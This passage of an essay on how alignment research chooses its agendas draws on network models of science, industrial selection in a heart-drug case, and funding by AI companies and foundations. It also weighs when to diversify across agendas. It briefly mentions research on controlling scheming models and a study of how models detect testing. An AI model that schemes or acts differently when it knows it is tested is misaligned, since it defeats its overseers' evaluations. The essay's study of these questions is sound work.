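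The objection refutes the general advice, but the worry about settling too early still applies to small fields with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues themselves accept that transient diversity helps in all the models they looked at. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) treat having fewer links as only one way to get that diversity.

Alignment researchers who experiment on large models have many colleagues and plenty of measurements, so bad luck in a few early trials should not mislead them for long. The theory agendas are much closer to the ten-researcher example, since they mostly have ten people or fewer and produce few results. One discouraging result that everybody hears about could end such an agenda.

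Everyone in alignment research would probably hear about a new result, because researchers post on a small number of forums, pass through the same fellowships and often share mentors. But some parts of the field may be less closely connected, since theorists rely on forums that many conference authors may not read.

### Doing what colleagues do

Zollman's researchers care only about which method works. Real ones also care about jobs, mentors and the respect of their colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a reward for doing what one's neighbours do. A researcher now chooses the method with the higher value of

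estimated success rate + k × (neighbours using it − neighbours using the other method)

where k is the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose a researcher has nine colleagues who all use the old method. The researcher believes that it works 50% of the time and that the new one works 60% of the time. They will still use the old method if k is more than about 0.006. At a k of 0.1, no amount of evidence could persuade them to be the only one using the new method.

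Weatherall and O'Connor simulated ten researchers in random networks choosing between two methods, one that succeeded 50% of the time and one that succeeded 55% of the time. With almost no conformity, groups ended up using the better method 96% of the time. When the conformity parameter, k, was 0.1, this fell to 55%, barely better than chance. Conformity did more harm when there were more methods to choose from. With five methods and a k of 0.5, groups settled on the best one 19% of the time, about the same as choosing at random, compared with more than 88% without conformity.

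Conformity also hides disagreement. When k was 1, everyone used the same method in 99% of runs, but everyone believed in their method in only about 16% of runs. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew that an early form of smallpox inoculation worked but hesitated to perform it in front of other English physicians.

The shape of the network matters more here than in Zollman's model. In the cycle, a researcher whose two neighbours disagree feels equal pressure from both sides and so can follow the evidence. In networks made of two tight groups joined by a single link, the groups settled on different methods in 25% to 50% of runs when conformity was strong enough. The researcher at the link could see that the other group's method was better but still followed their own group.

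Mistrust can have a similar result even when nobody wants to conform. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models researchers who give less weight to evidence from people who disagree with them. They split into lasting factions, and their opinions on unrelated questions become correlated. Something like this could happen in alignment if people who expect an AI takeover discounted benchmark results because of who produced them, and experimenters discounted theory for the same reason.

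We don't know how strong conformity is among alignment researchers. It could be strong, because newcomers need a mentor and a job, and the large experimental agendas have most of the mentors and jobs. Weatherall and O'Connor also found that conformity does less harm when the better method is much better, since researchers then lose more by going along with the group. They suggest that false beliefs often survive because their consequences are distant. A researcher on a poor alignment agenda may face no consequences until AI is far more capable, and may have had a successful career by then. An anonymous survey could test for conformity by asking researchers which agenda they would choose if pay, mentors and prestige were equal. If many named an agenda other than their own, the field's apparent agreement would be weaker evidence.

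### Keeping two theories in mind

In all these models, researchers share results or copy behaviour, but they cannot hold two rival explanations and tell each other which one they favour. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a model in which they can. A "pluralist" agent keeps several theories, each with its own set of predictions and a weight for how much the agent supports it. A "monist" agent has a single set of estimates and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

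Hallgren and colleagues used a simplified version of an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. Under the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and should lose mass, while under the oxygen theory it takes something in and should gain mass. In one experiment, 24 pluralist agents saw evidence for phlogiston for 80 rounds, then the evidence began to favour oxygen. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly, and the other 20 saw very little of it.

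When the agents told each other which theory they favoured, the 20 became almost certain of oxygen. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 did not become that certain within the simulation's 600 rounds. They moved towards oxygen even more slowly than agents who shared nothing, although their predictions were slightly better.

Hallgren and colleagues answer the question in their title with a tentative no. They have a good case that models need this distinction, since a monist agent cannot register that its explanation has changed. The case that pluralist communities make better discoveries is much weaker, and they do not claim to have established it. Their agents receive both theories at the start, never lose either, and do not choose their own experiments, so a promising theory cannot disappear for lack of testing as it can in Zollman's model. The four well-informed agents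 also happened to be right, and a confident minority that was wrong could presumably spread its opinion in the same way.

Alignment researchers share opinions as freely as results, which can make the field settle too early. Suppose an interpretability team reports that a tool did worse than a simple probe. Other researchers can combine that result with their own. If a senior researcher adds that the whole agenda is a dead end, people with little evidence of their own may switch agendas because of the remark. That may be the right choice if the researcher knows a lot more than they do. But when many people repeat the remark, newcomers can mistake one person's judgment for several independent ones.

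### Results in weeks and results in years

Zollman's model also assumes that every trial's results arrive at the end of the round. In alignment, an experimental team can often test an idea in weeks, and AI agents can be even faster, but a theory may take years to produce anything others can judge.

Suppose researchers start with the same Beta(2,2) belief about how often each of two new methods works. The experimental method works 55% of the time and gives a result every week. The theoretical method works 60% of the time, but its first result takes more than two years. After 100 weeks, there is about an 82% chance that the estimate for the experimental method is above one half. The estimate for the theoretical method is still exactly one half, because it has produced no results. Researchers who choose the method with the higher estimate will therefore probably all leave the theoretical method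 before its first result, even though it works more often.

Fast feedback can also hurt experimental methods by exposing their failures quickly, as it did with sparse autoencoders. A theory can keep its supporters for a decade partly because no result settles whether it is right. The imbalance in feedback probably affects newcomers most, since they have no stake in either method and see many recent results from experiments but almost none from theory.

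A sensible newcomer would ask how many results each agenda should have produced by now, given the time and people it has had. Few people know enough about both kinds of work to answer. In the forum post *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, an alignment researcher at the company Conjecture complains that there are still no good descriptions of which ways of gaining knowledge suit which circumstances.

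Copying whatever looks successful can be harmful even when all results arrive at the same speed. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained on data the scientists had collected. Scientists whose theories fitted the data badly tended to copy parts of other scientists' theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the copying favoured theories that seemed to do well, and measured how well the theories performed on data from the whole simulated world.

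The scientists overestimated their theories whether or not they copied each other, and did so more as the problem became more complex. A strong preference for apparent success made the worst theories better, the best ones worse, and the average slightly worse. The scientists dropped bad ideas efficiently, but they also became more alike and explored less. Louis and Dubova then searched for the social habits that made theories look most successful. Compared with communities whose habits were random, communities with these habits ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

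Louis and Dubova caution that the results depend heavily on the structure of the simulated world and may apply little to real science. All the scientists in a given run copied in the same way, so the simulations do not show how a community whose members copy in different ways would do.

How much the finding matters for alignment depends partly on whether the field needs its best method to be excellent or its worst to be adequate. If one very good method could make powerful AI safe and every developer could adopt it, improving the worst methods at the expense of the best would be a bad trade. The search for a way to align superintelligence fits this description. The same trade could be worth making if the main danger came from the least careful developer, which fits much of the work on current products. Researchers hoping for a breakthrough therefore have more reason to distrust early success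 than those trying to spread good practice.

### Learning from substitutes

The network models differ most from alignment research in how success is measured. In Zollman's model, every trial is a fair sample of the thing researchers care about, so a field that keeps testing a method will eventually learn how good it is. No alignment agenda has been tested on the outcome that matters most, whether AI far more capable than people stays safe. As substitutes, experimenters use benchmark scores and simulated dilemmas, and theorists use theorems about idealised agents.

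More tests on today's models can lead a field to a worse choice of method if those models are a poor substitute for much stronger ones. Suppose one method succeeds in 70% of tests on today's models but will succeed only 30% of the time on much stronger ones, while a rival succeeds 55% of the time on both. The first method has a 68% chance of being ahead after ten tests of each, and a 98% chance after 100 tests of each. A larger sample protects the field from choosing the wrong method in Zollman's model, but here it makes the field more confident in the wrong one.

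More isolation would not solve this either. Sparse networks help Zollman's researchers because different people have bad luck at different times. If every group uses the same benchmark, they all share its flaws however little they talk to each other. The groups would need different kinds of tests and a way to judge which will still be informative for stronger models.

Alignment is also less likely than the field in the model to get stuck on one method. Zollman notes that a field would not be trapped if work on the old method also taught people about the new one, and some alignment experiments do this. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's plan for debate combines experiments with a theorem, so work on large models could show that a neglected theory deserves another look, provided someone knows the theory well enough to notice.

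## How laboratories and funders shape the choice of agenda

The researchers in Zollman's model all have the same resources. Real researchers depend on companies and foundations for salaries, grants and computing power, and whoever provides these can move a field towards one method without changing anybody's mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe and model how this happened in medicine.

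### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped to prevent them with drugs that make the heartbeat regular. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might sometimes make things worse. His group treated only high-risk patients and took years to judge a drug, because they looked at whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged a drug within days or weeks by whether it suppressed irregular beats.

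Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They had Morganroth chair their conference on how regulators should assess the drugs, where one speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the quick measure published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, and eventually cardiologists with no company funding used the measure too. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

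Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with the companies, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs. The companies did not need to corrupt anyone, because they gave more resources to people who already used a convenient measure. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection.

### How selection works in the model

Holman and Bruner added this process to Zollman's model. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and a company's drug that works 45% of the time. The researchers differ in how many trials they run and in how they measure success, and a lenient measure can make the drug look better. Each round, there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies an existing researcher's measure. Researchers who run more trials are proportionally more likely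 to be copied.

The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose measure favors its drug by more than a set margin. They then produce more of the data that their colleagues see, and they train more of the newcomers.

In a simplified version, this adds up quickly. Suppose 5 of the 20 researchers use the measure the company prefers, the other 15 use a different one, and everyone runs 75 trials per round without company money. Newcomers who adopt the preferred measure also get the extra trials the company funds.

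| Extra trials for each favoured researcher | Their share of all trials at the start | Chance that everyone ends up using their measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 30% | 68% |
| 100 | 44% | 98% |

In Holman and Bruner's full simulations, even modest company funding made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the chance further. When all the researchers measured success in the same accurate way, the company had nobody to select. Using different measures of success did harm even without a company, because some were wrong. So the benefits of trying several methods do not automatically extend to having several standards of success.

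Using an independent public funder to correct the bias made it worse when the funder rewarded the most productive researchers. Suppose it supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher who could run only 60 alone qualifies if the company funds another 20, while a colleague who runs 70 without help does not. The field did much better when the public funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

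In this model, the company's product is always the worse option, so selection can only do harm. An AI company might instead favour methods that make AI safer, and the same process would then spread good methods. In both cases, the result depends much less on the honesty of the people involved than on whether the companies' standard of success is a good one. Alignment researchers, like the cardiologists, have to rely on measures they can get quickly in place of the outcome they care about.

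### Narrowing in AI research as a whole

People had similar worries about AI in general before alignment research grew. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it is not the best. Researchers had most of the key ideas behind today's neural networks by the late 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time ran these networks badly and suited symbolic approaches better. Neural networks took off around 2012, after researchers began to train them on graphics chips designed for video games.

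In 2020, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos analysed AI preprints in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* They found that the variety of topics had stagnated, and that work involving companies was less varied and more influential than purely academic work. Company researchers tended to specialise in methods that need a lot of data and compute. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites their study and work by Frank as evidence that AI research increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies take part.

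This history can support opposite conclusions about alignment. If companies build only large neural networks, alignment researchers have a good reason to study them, whatever accident made them dominant. But this design may be unusually hard to make safe, and nobody will find out unless the alternatives get funding. An approach's luck can also change, as it has for formal verification, which now benefits from language models that companies built for other reasons.

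### What AI companies might be selecting for

Companies influence the choice of agenda most directly through hiring. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites an estimate that 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry. Students who want that option have a reason to learn to train large models instead of proving theorems. But many alignment researchers would presumably choose experiments anyway, because they find arguments like Hoogland's and Barak's convincing. The 70% estimate covers AI in general, and nobody seems to have measured how much pay affects the choice of agenda in alignment.

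Companies also control access to the most capable models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that about 90% of notable AI models came from industry by 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight restrictions and require the company's approval to publish. Companies can therefore choose which outsiders do the most relevant experiments, much as the drug companies chose their cardiologists. Control over access does not easily explain why so few people do theory, though. Theorists don't need unreleased models, so the restrictions should, if anything, push outsiders towards theory, yet most university researchers study trained models.

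Some alignment methods also improve products. Preference training made chatbots pleasant to use, and Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. They compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025 to see which topics companies favour. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and by the end of the period only the universities were still paying attention to ethics and bias.

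The more detailed counts fit a commercial explanation fairly well. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and universities published 53. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, companies published 24 and universities 28. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so relative to total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. Customers want accurate models, whereas a study of how a chatbot spreads falsehoods could embarrass the company that sells it. The counts are small and come from keyword searches, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

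Research on social media offers a parallel. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the papers it examined had ties to industry. These ties were more common in studies of how users share misinformation than in studies of how the platforms operate, which are the studies most likely to reveal harm from the platforms' design.

Strauss and colleagues blame both money and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. People with that belief would care more about a model's goals than about its medical advice even if they had nothing to sell, so counting topics cannot separate the two motives. Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%), which would be odd if they saw such work only as a threat to sales.

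Fast results could matter as well, since an experimental team can publish several papers while a theorist is still working on one. Company support also seems to help papers get noticed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) used the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers also cited newer work. In Holman and Bruner's terms, newcomers are likely to copy frequently cited researchers.

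Company-funded research may get more citations because it is better. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that papers written jointly by companies and universities are more likely to produce novel and important knowledge. Some of the differences that Gnewuch and colleagues found are also small. Company-funded papers cited each other only about 2% more often than they cited work with other types of funding. Companies funded 10% of the papers in that period, while public and non-profit funders supported 51%. These data end in 2022, before the rapid growth in safety research.

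Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, which may have wanted to keep results from competitors. A company that publishes less will have fewer imitators, although it can still influence people through hiring.

All of this would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies fund what they think will work. Work with little commercial value is the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. Google DeepMind spent heavily on sparse autoencoders, which did little for its products, and its interpretability team moved away from them after disappointing test results. Research on how to control a scheming model is also hard to explain as marketing. These cases suggest that beliefs about safety influence what companies fund. But the cardiologists also believed in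 their quick measure, and industrial selection can happen even when researchers are sincere, as long as companies back some of them more than others.

### Who is behind the papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which counted 2,328 safety papers at three conferences, also has data on the organisations behind them. Its compilers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check the matches. About 600 papers had a confirmed link, and the compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations.

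Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies appear on at most about 10% of safety papers. When the compilers count only the organisation that led each paper, MATS comes first with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. So Google DeepMind's researchers worked on about 65 papers that other organisations led. Company researchers often act as mentors on such projects, which lets them pass on their methods without hiring anyone.

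In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. About 85% of the growth between those years came from papers with no known link to these companies, training programmes or foundations, which goes against the simple claim that they control the field.

This rules out the idea that companies pay for most safety research, at least at these conferences, but researchers without company ties could still be imitating those who have them. In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers have no company money when they choose a method, yet they tend to copy researchers who do. One test for imitation would be to compare the topics of the 150 linked papers with those of the other 804, year by year. If unlinked researchers took up each topic a year or two after the companies did, imitation would look more likely. The timing alone would not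 prove it, because they might just be responding to the same new models.

The acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next most credited charitable funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Researchers who want charitable money for alignment have had few other places to go, so Open Philanthropy's preferences matter more than one would expect from a 5% share.

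### Open Philanthropy's list

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and more if enough good proposals came in. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at around $12 million.

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals covers 21 research areas. Stars mark the eight it was especially eager to fund, and daggers mark three where applicants should expect a high bar. Only one area is theoretical by name, the study of inductive biases, or why training leads to one solution when several would fit the data equally well. Two others depend mainly on new ideas, one seeking clearer concepts for thinking about the risks of powerful AI and the other entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A fourth, on estimating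 the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, mixes theory and experiment much as the Alignment Research Center does. Between one and four of the areas are therefore theoretical, depending on how strictly one counts, and none of the 21 is about formal verification. The area on rare misbehaviour has a star, but the two that need new ideas both have daggers.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for its priorities. It wanted to make language-model agents safe by the time they reach roughly human ability, which it thought could happen within a few years. This goal favours experiments on current models. It also wanted techniques that would still work on superintelligence, so it called for "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. It accepted that such research can take decades to become useful, but thought there might be enough time.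 Theory has a much bigger role in this second reason than in the list of areas.

Part of the explanation is that the foundation chose areas it knew how to judge. It described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said it was not meant to identify the most important work. This is sensible for a single round of grants, since evaluators who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones will waste money. Over many rounds, it could produce something like industrial selection, even with no company involved. Evaluators fund the areas they know, more researchers train in those areas, and some of them become the next evaluators.

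Open Philanthropy's staff have some ways to resist this. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship with the foundation's technical safety team, says fellows might talk to potential grantees and "pitch them on important neglected work". That only helps if somebody on the team can recognise such work in fields they don't know well.

### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute started from nearly the opposite position when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The organisers explain in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that they deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates. They divided the agenda into 11 parts by academic discipline so that people from outside the field could find questions suited to their skills.

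Five of the 11 areas are mostly theoretical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. Reinforcement learning is partly theoretical, since the agenda includes both evaluations and guarantees there. Cognitive science adds research on people. The other four areas (interpretability, benchmark design, training and elicitation methods, and AI control) are the kinds of work that already dominate alignment research. By this count, about half the areas are theoretical, compared with at most a fifth of Open Philanthropy's.

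Complexity theorists can work on the theorems behind debate. Learning theorists study when a system trained on one set of examples will behave well on others. Economists have long studied how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-writer and want different things, which is close to the problem of supervising a very capable AI.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results of the first funding round. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, about one in 13 of the original applications. The total budget was £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Many researchers would evidently work on alignment if they were funded, though the number of applications doesn't show how many of the rejected ones were good.

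One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how to design the rules and information around an AI system, including what it should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. LawZero received money for Bengio's Scientist AI. Other grants support ordinary experimental work. For instance, five researchers at the ELLIS Institute will spend two years studying how models detect that someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

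Without a breakdown of the £27 million by discipline, nobody can say how much went to theory. Large experiments can cost far more than a theorist's salary, so half the listed research areas could easily receive less than half the funds. The two calls were also aimed at different applicants. Open Philanthropy wanted machine-learning researchers to move into safety, while UK AISI wanted specialists from many fields to apply their own methods to a new problem. The British approach reduces the need for retraining, but the funders then need people who can explain the alignment problem to specialists such as economists. UK AISI offers its grantees an expert researcher to discuss ideas with, which should help.

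### A company that pays for alternatives

AI companies provided some of the Alignment Project's money. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed it from the start, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives reasons close to Kitcher's argument for dividing a field. OpenAI devotes much of its own alignment work to methods that scale. It thinks companies have an advantage in research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute, but not in many other kinds of research. It also wants to support work that would matter if "today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" as expected, so it hopes for outside work that is "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated".

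A group outside OpenAI that trained slightly different models in slightly different ways would probably share many of OpenAI's mistakes, whereas a complexity theorist would make different ones. A company that cared only about promoting its own methods would have little reason to pay for the theorist's work.

The gift is weaker evidence about how OpenAI divides its own effort. A company can believe that its internal work is too narrow and still find it easier to donate money than to hire theorists. It also risks little by funding distant alternatives that would take years to threaten its plans. Still, the arrangement differs importantly from the heart-drug case. The drug companies picked their own researchers and dropped Winkle after the results turned bad, while OpenAI paid into a fund that others run and says its money does not influence the selection.

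Holman and Bruner's simulations suggest that funders should discount work that company resources made possible. The fund does not fully follow this remedy. One of UK AISI's criteria was the capability of the team, and a researcher who has had a company's models and compute will usually have a stronger record. Discounting such work fairly would be hard, since reviewers would have to guess what each applicant could have achieved without those resources.

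### One round, and then another funder

Researchers who change fields need to know that funding will still be available in a few years. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", although UK AISI still expected to run other academic grants. The 41 teams whose full proposals went unfunded may now have no obvious place to submit them. A single round of grants is a poor way to build a small agenda that needs a critical mass of people, because an economist who has spent two years learning about alignment may have to return to economics just as the work becomes useful.

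Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also backed the Alignment Project, had its own call for proposals open until May 2026. It offered grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1 million to $5 million or more, and was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants. Its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy, because researchers add data and compute and hope that good properties will emerge. The agenda includes some theoretical questions, such as which predictions about inductive biases hold in practice.

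On scalable oversight, though, Schmidt Sciences considers most of the work so far theoretical and wants more experiments, now that models are capable enough to make them worthwhile. A field can evidently have too little theory overall but too few experiments on a particular question, so moving money from experiments to theory in every area would make some of the gaps worse.

Schmidt Sciences also tries to avoid relying on bad measures of success. Its call for proposals lists benchmarks "without a credible validity argument" among the common reasons for rejection. Applicants have to explain why a good score would predict good behaviour in real use, or after somebody has trained a model to do well on the test. That requirement could do as much as a quota for theorists to counter industrial selection, in which industry support favours some methods over others, because this selection does its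 damage through bad measures of success. The call also offers computing resources and credits for using companies' models. These help experimenters more than theorists, but they make experimenters less dependent on a company's goodwill.

Coefficient Giving's later spending has been less cautious than its 2025 list. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* recounts the funding history of Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks and whose founders include Hoogland. Timaeus began in August 2023 with $143,000 that four individuals had chosen to give through Manifund, a platform for small grants. It later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. It is unclear how much of that will pay for theory. But the grant is about four times the budget of the 2025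 call and more than four times that of the Alignment Project, so one funding decision by Coefficient Giving can involve more money than all 60 of UK AISI's combined.

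## How much diversity would be best

The best share of alignment funding for theory, verification or anything else depends on facts that differ between agendas and change over time, so no fixed percentage is right. A funder with money for one more team can instead ask how much the team would add to each agenda, whether the agendas would fail for the same reason, how soon somebody will need the results, and whether anyone could rebuild a field later if the funder neglects it now.

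### Where the next team should go

Suppose an alignment method can work only if some premise about AI is true. For instance, a method tested on today's models may need stronger models to behave in similar ways. In an example with invented numbers, approach A's premise has a 60% chance of being true, approach B's has a 30% chance, and the two are independent. If an approach's premise is true, each team working on it succeeds with probability r, independently of the other teams. If the premise is false, they all fail.

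One team already works on A. If r is 50%, a second team on A brings the chance that somebody succeeds to

0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45

and putting the second team on B instead gives

1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)(1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.405

The team should therefore join A. If r is 90%, the same calculation gives 0.594 for A and 0.664 for B, so the team should go to B. This is because one very good team has already done most of what anyone can do with A, and another team on A doesn't help if the premise is false.

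More generally, when A has n teams and B has none, the next team should go to B once

(1 − r)ⁿ < [pB / (1 − pB)] / [pA / (1 − pA)]

The left side is the chance that all n teams fail even though A's premise is true. The right side is the chance that B's premise is true divided by the chance that A's is, here 2/7. So B should get its first team once A's teams together would have at least a 71% chance of success if A's premise were true. That takes one team if r is 90%, two if r is 50%, and 25 if r is 5%. Two people who agree on how likely each premise is could therefore give a funder opposite advice because they disagree about r.

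Diversifying can substantially raise the chance of success once many teams already work on the favourite. With r at 50%, ten teams on A have a 59.9% chance of success. The best split, six on A and four on B, raises it to 70.6%, but moving just one team to B achieves more than half of that gain, bringing the chance to 65.9%.

All this assumes that the premises are independent. The table shows the chance of success with two teams when the premises are not independent.

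| Where the second team goes | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| B, if its premise can be true only when A's is false | 45.0% | 81.0% |
| B, if the premises are unrelated | 40.5% | 66.4% |
| B, if its premise can be true only when A's is true | 37.5% | 56.7% |

In the last row, assigning a team to B is never worthwhile, however many teams A has. B cannot succeed in any case where A's premise is false, so it is not a sensible hedge, even if its techniques are quite different from A's.

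### Different methods, shared premises

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques that developers use together. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten. Even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten raises the total risk to at least 1%, which is at least a hundred million times the risk with independent failures.

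Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The techniques include training on human or AI feedback, debate, Scientist AI, and changing a model's internal activity along directions linked to concepts such as honesty. Some weaknesses are specific to one technique, such as debate's reliance on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones. Others could affect many techniques at once, such as a sudden jump in capability or developers' refusal to accept a "safety tax", meaning the extra expense or lost performance of a safe system. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, although they also differ notably. They think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest to a more reliable one that resembles them.

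Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and Scientist AI is the only technique in it that aims at safety by design. Formal verification would probably share at least one of its weaknesses, the safety tax, since they note that provably safe systems might perform too poorly for anyone to adopt them. So a funder who supports verification as a hedge against surprises inside neural networks is not also hedging against companies that won't give up performance for safety.

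Suppose ten agendas all assume that developers will keep using present training techniques, and that this assumption has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 58% overall. An eleventh agenda with the same assumption would add half a percentage point, while one that did not need the assumption would add about four points, even if its chance of success were only 10%.

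Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, give some support to varying methods under a shared premise. They simulated a community looking for the statistical model that had generated its data. Some scientists made small changes to the accepted model, some added interactions between its variables, some ignored it and picked a model at random, and some repeated the previous experiment. An equal mixture of the four did best across several aims, including finding the true model quickly and keeping it once found. But the scientists all searched the same list of 14 models, which always included the true one, and a field whose list omits the right answer would not find it by mixing search methods.

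Funders could ask each applicant which assumptions, if false, would make the method fail, then compare the answers across all their grants to see how much the assumptions vary. Two interpretability teams might differ more in their assumptions than an interpretability team and a training team do.

### How much time is left

An agenda is worth nothing if it finishes after somebody has built the AI it was meant to make safe. If the chance that somebody builds that AI in any given year is h, an agenda that takes t years finishes in time with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Suppose an experimental agenda takes three years and a theoretical one takes ten. If h is 10%, they finish in time with probabilities of 73% and 35%, so the theoretical agenda is the better choice if its results would be worth more than about twice as much. If h is 30%, the probabilities are 34% and 3%, and its results would have to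 be worth about 12 times as much.

Deadlines also lower the value of exploration, because trying an unfamiliar method helps only if there is time to act on the result. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, simulated up to 96 researchers choosing between methods that worked 50% and 49% of the time. In groups of 12 or more, the best network after 2,000 rounds had about 35% of all possible links, while the best after 10,000 rounds had closer to 20%. A community with more time can therefore benefit from more of the variety that sparse links preserve.

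*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) likewise recommends more exploration when accuracy matters most and less when a field needs a decent answer quickly. That advice is hard for alignment researchers to follow, because an answer that is either wrong or late could be disastrous.

People who favour theory reply that slow work has to start early. Starting the ten-year agenda three years late reduces its chance of finishing in time from 35% to 25% if h is 10%, but only from about 3% to 1% if h is 30%, and from 90% to 88% if h is 1%. The argument for starting now is therefore strongest for people who expect powerful AI neither very soon nor very late.

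Another reply is that AI will do much of the work, so theory may take less than ten years. With a constant yearly risk, the comparison depends only on the gap between the two finishing dates. If AI makes experimenters ten times as fast and theorists one and a half times as fast, as in the earlier example, the experiments take about four months and the theory just under seven years. The gap shrinks from seven years to 6.4, and at an h of 30% the theory has to be worth about ten times as much as the experiments, instead of 12 times. So theory can become a slightly better bet even when AI helps experimenters far more. This ignores that the same AI labour may bring the deadline closer, which would make theory a worse bet.

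### Two views of AI labour

How much human research is worth doing now also depends on how it will combine with AI research. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simple views. In the additive view, alignment succeeds if human and AI research add up to a large enough total. If AI will do 99 units of work and people one, doubling the human contribution raises the total by 1%, so people might as well concentrate on getting work out of future AI systems safely.

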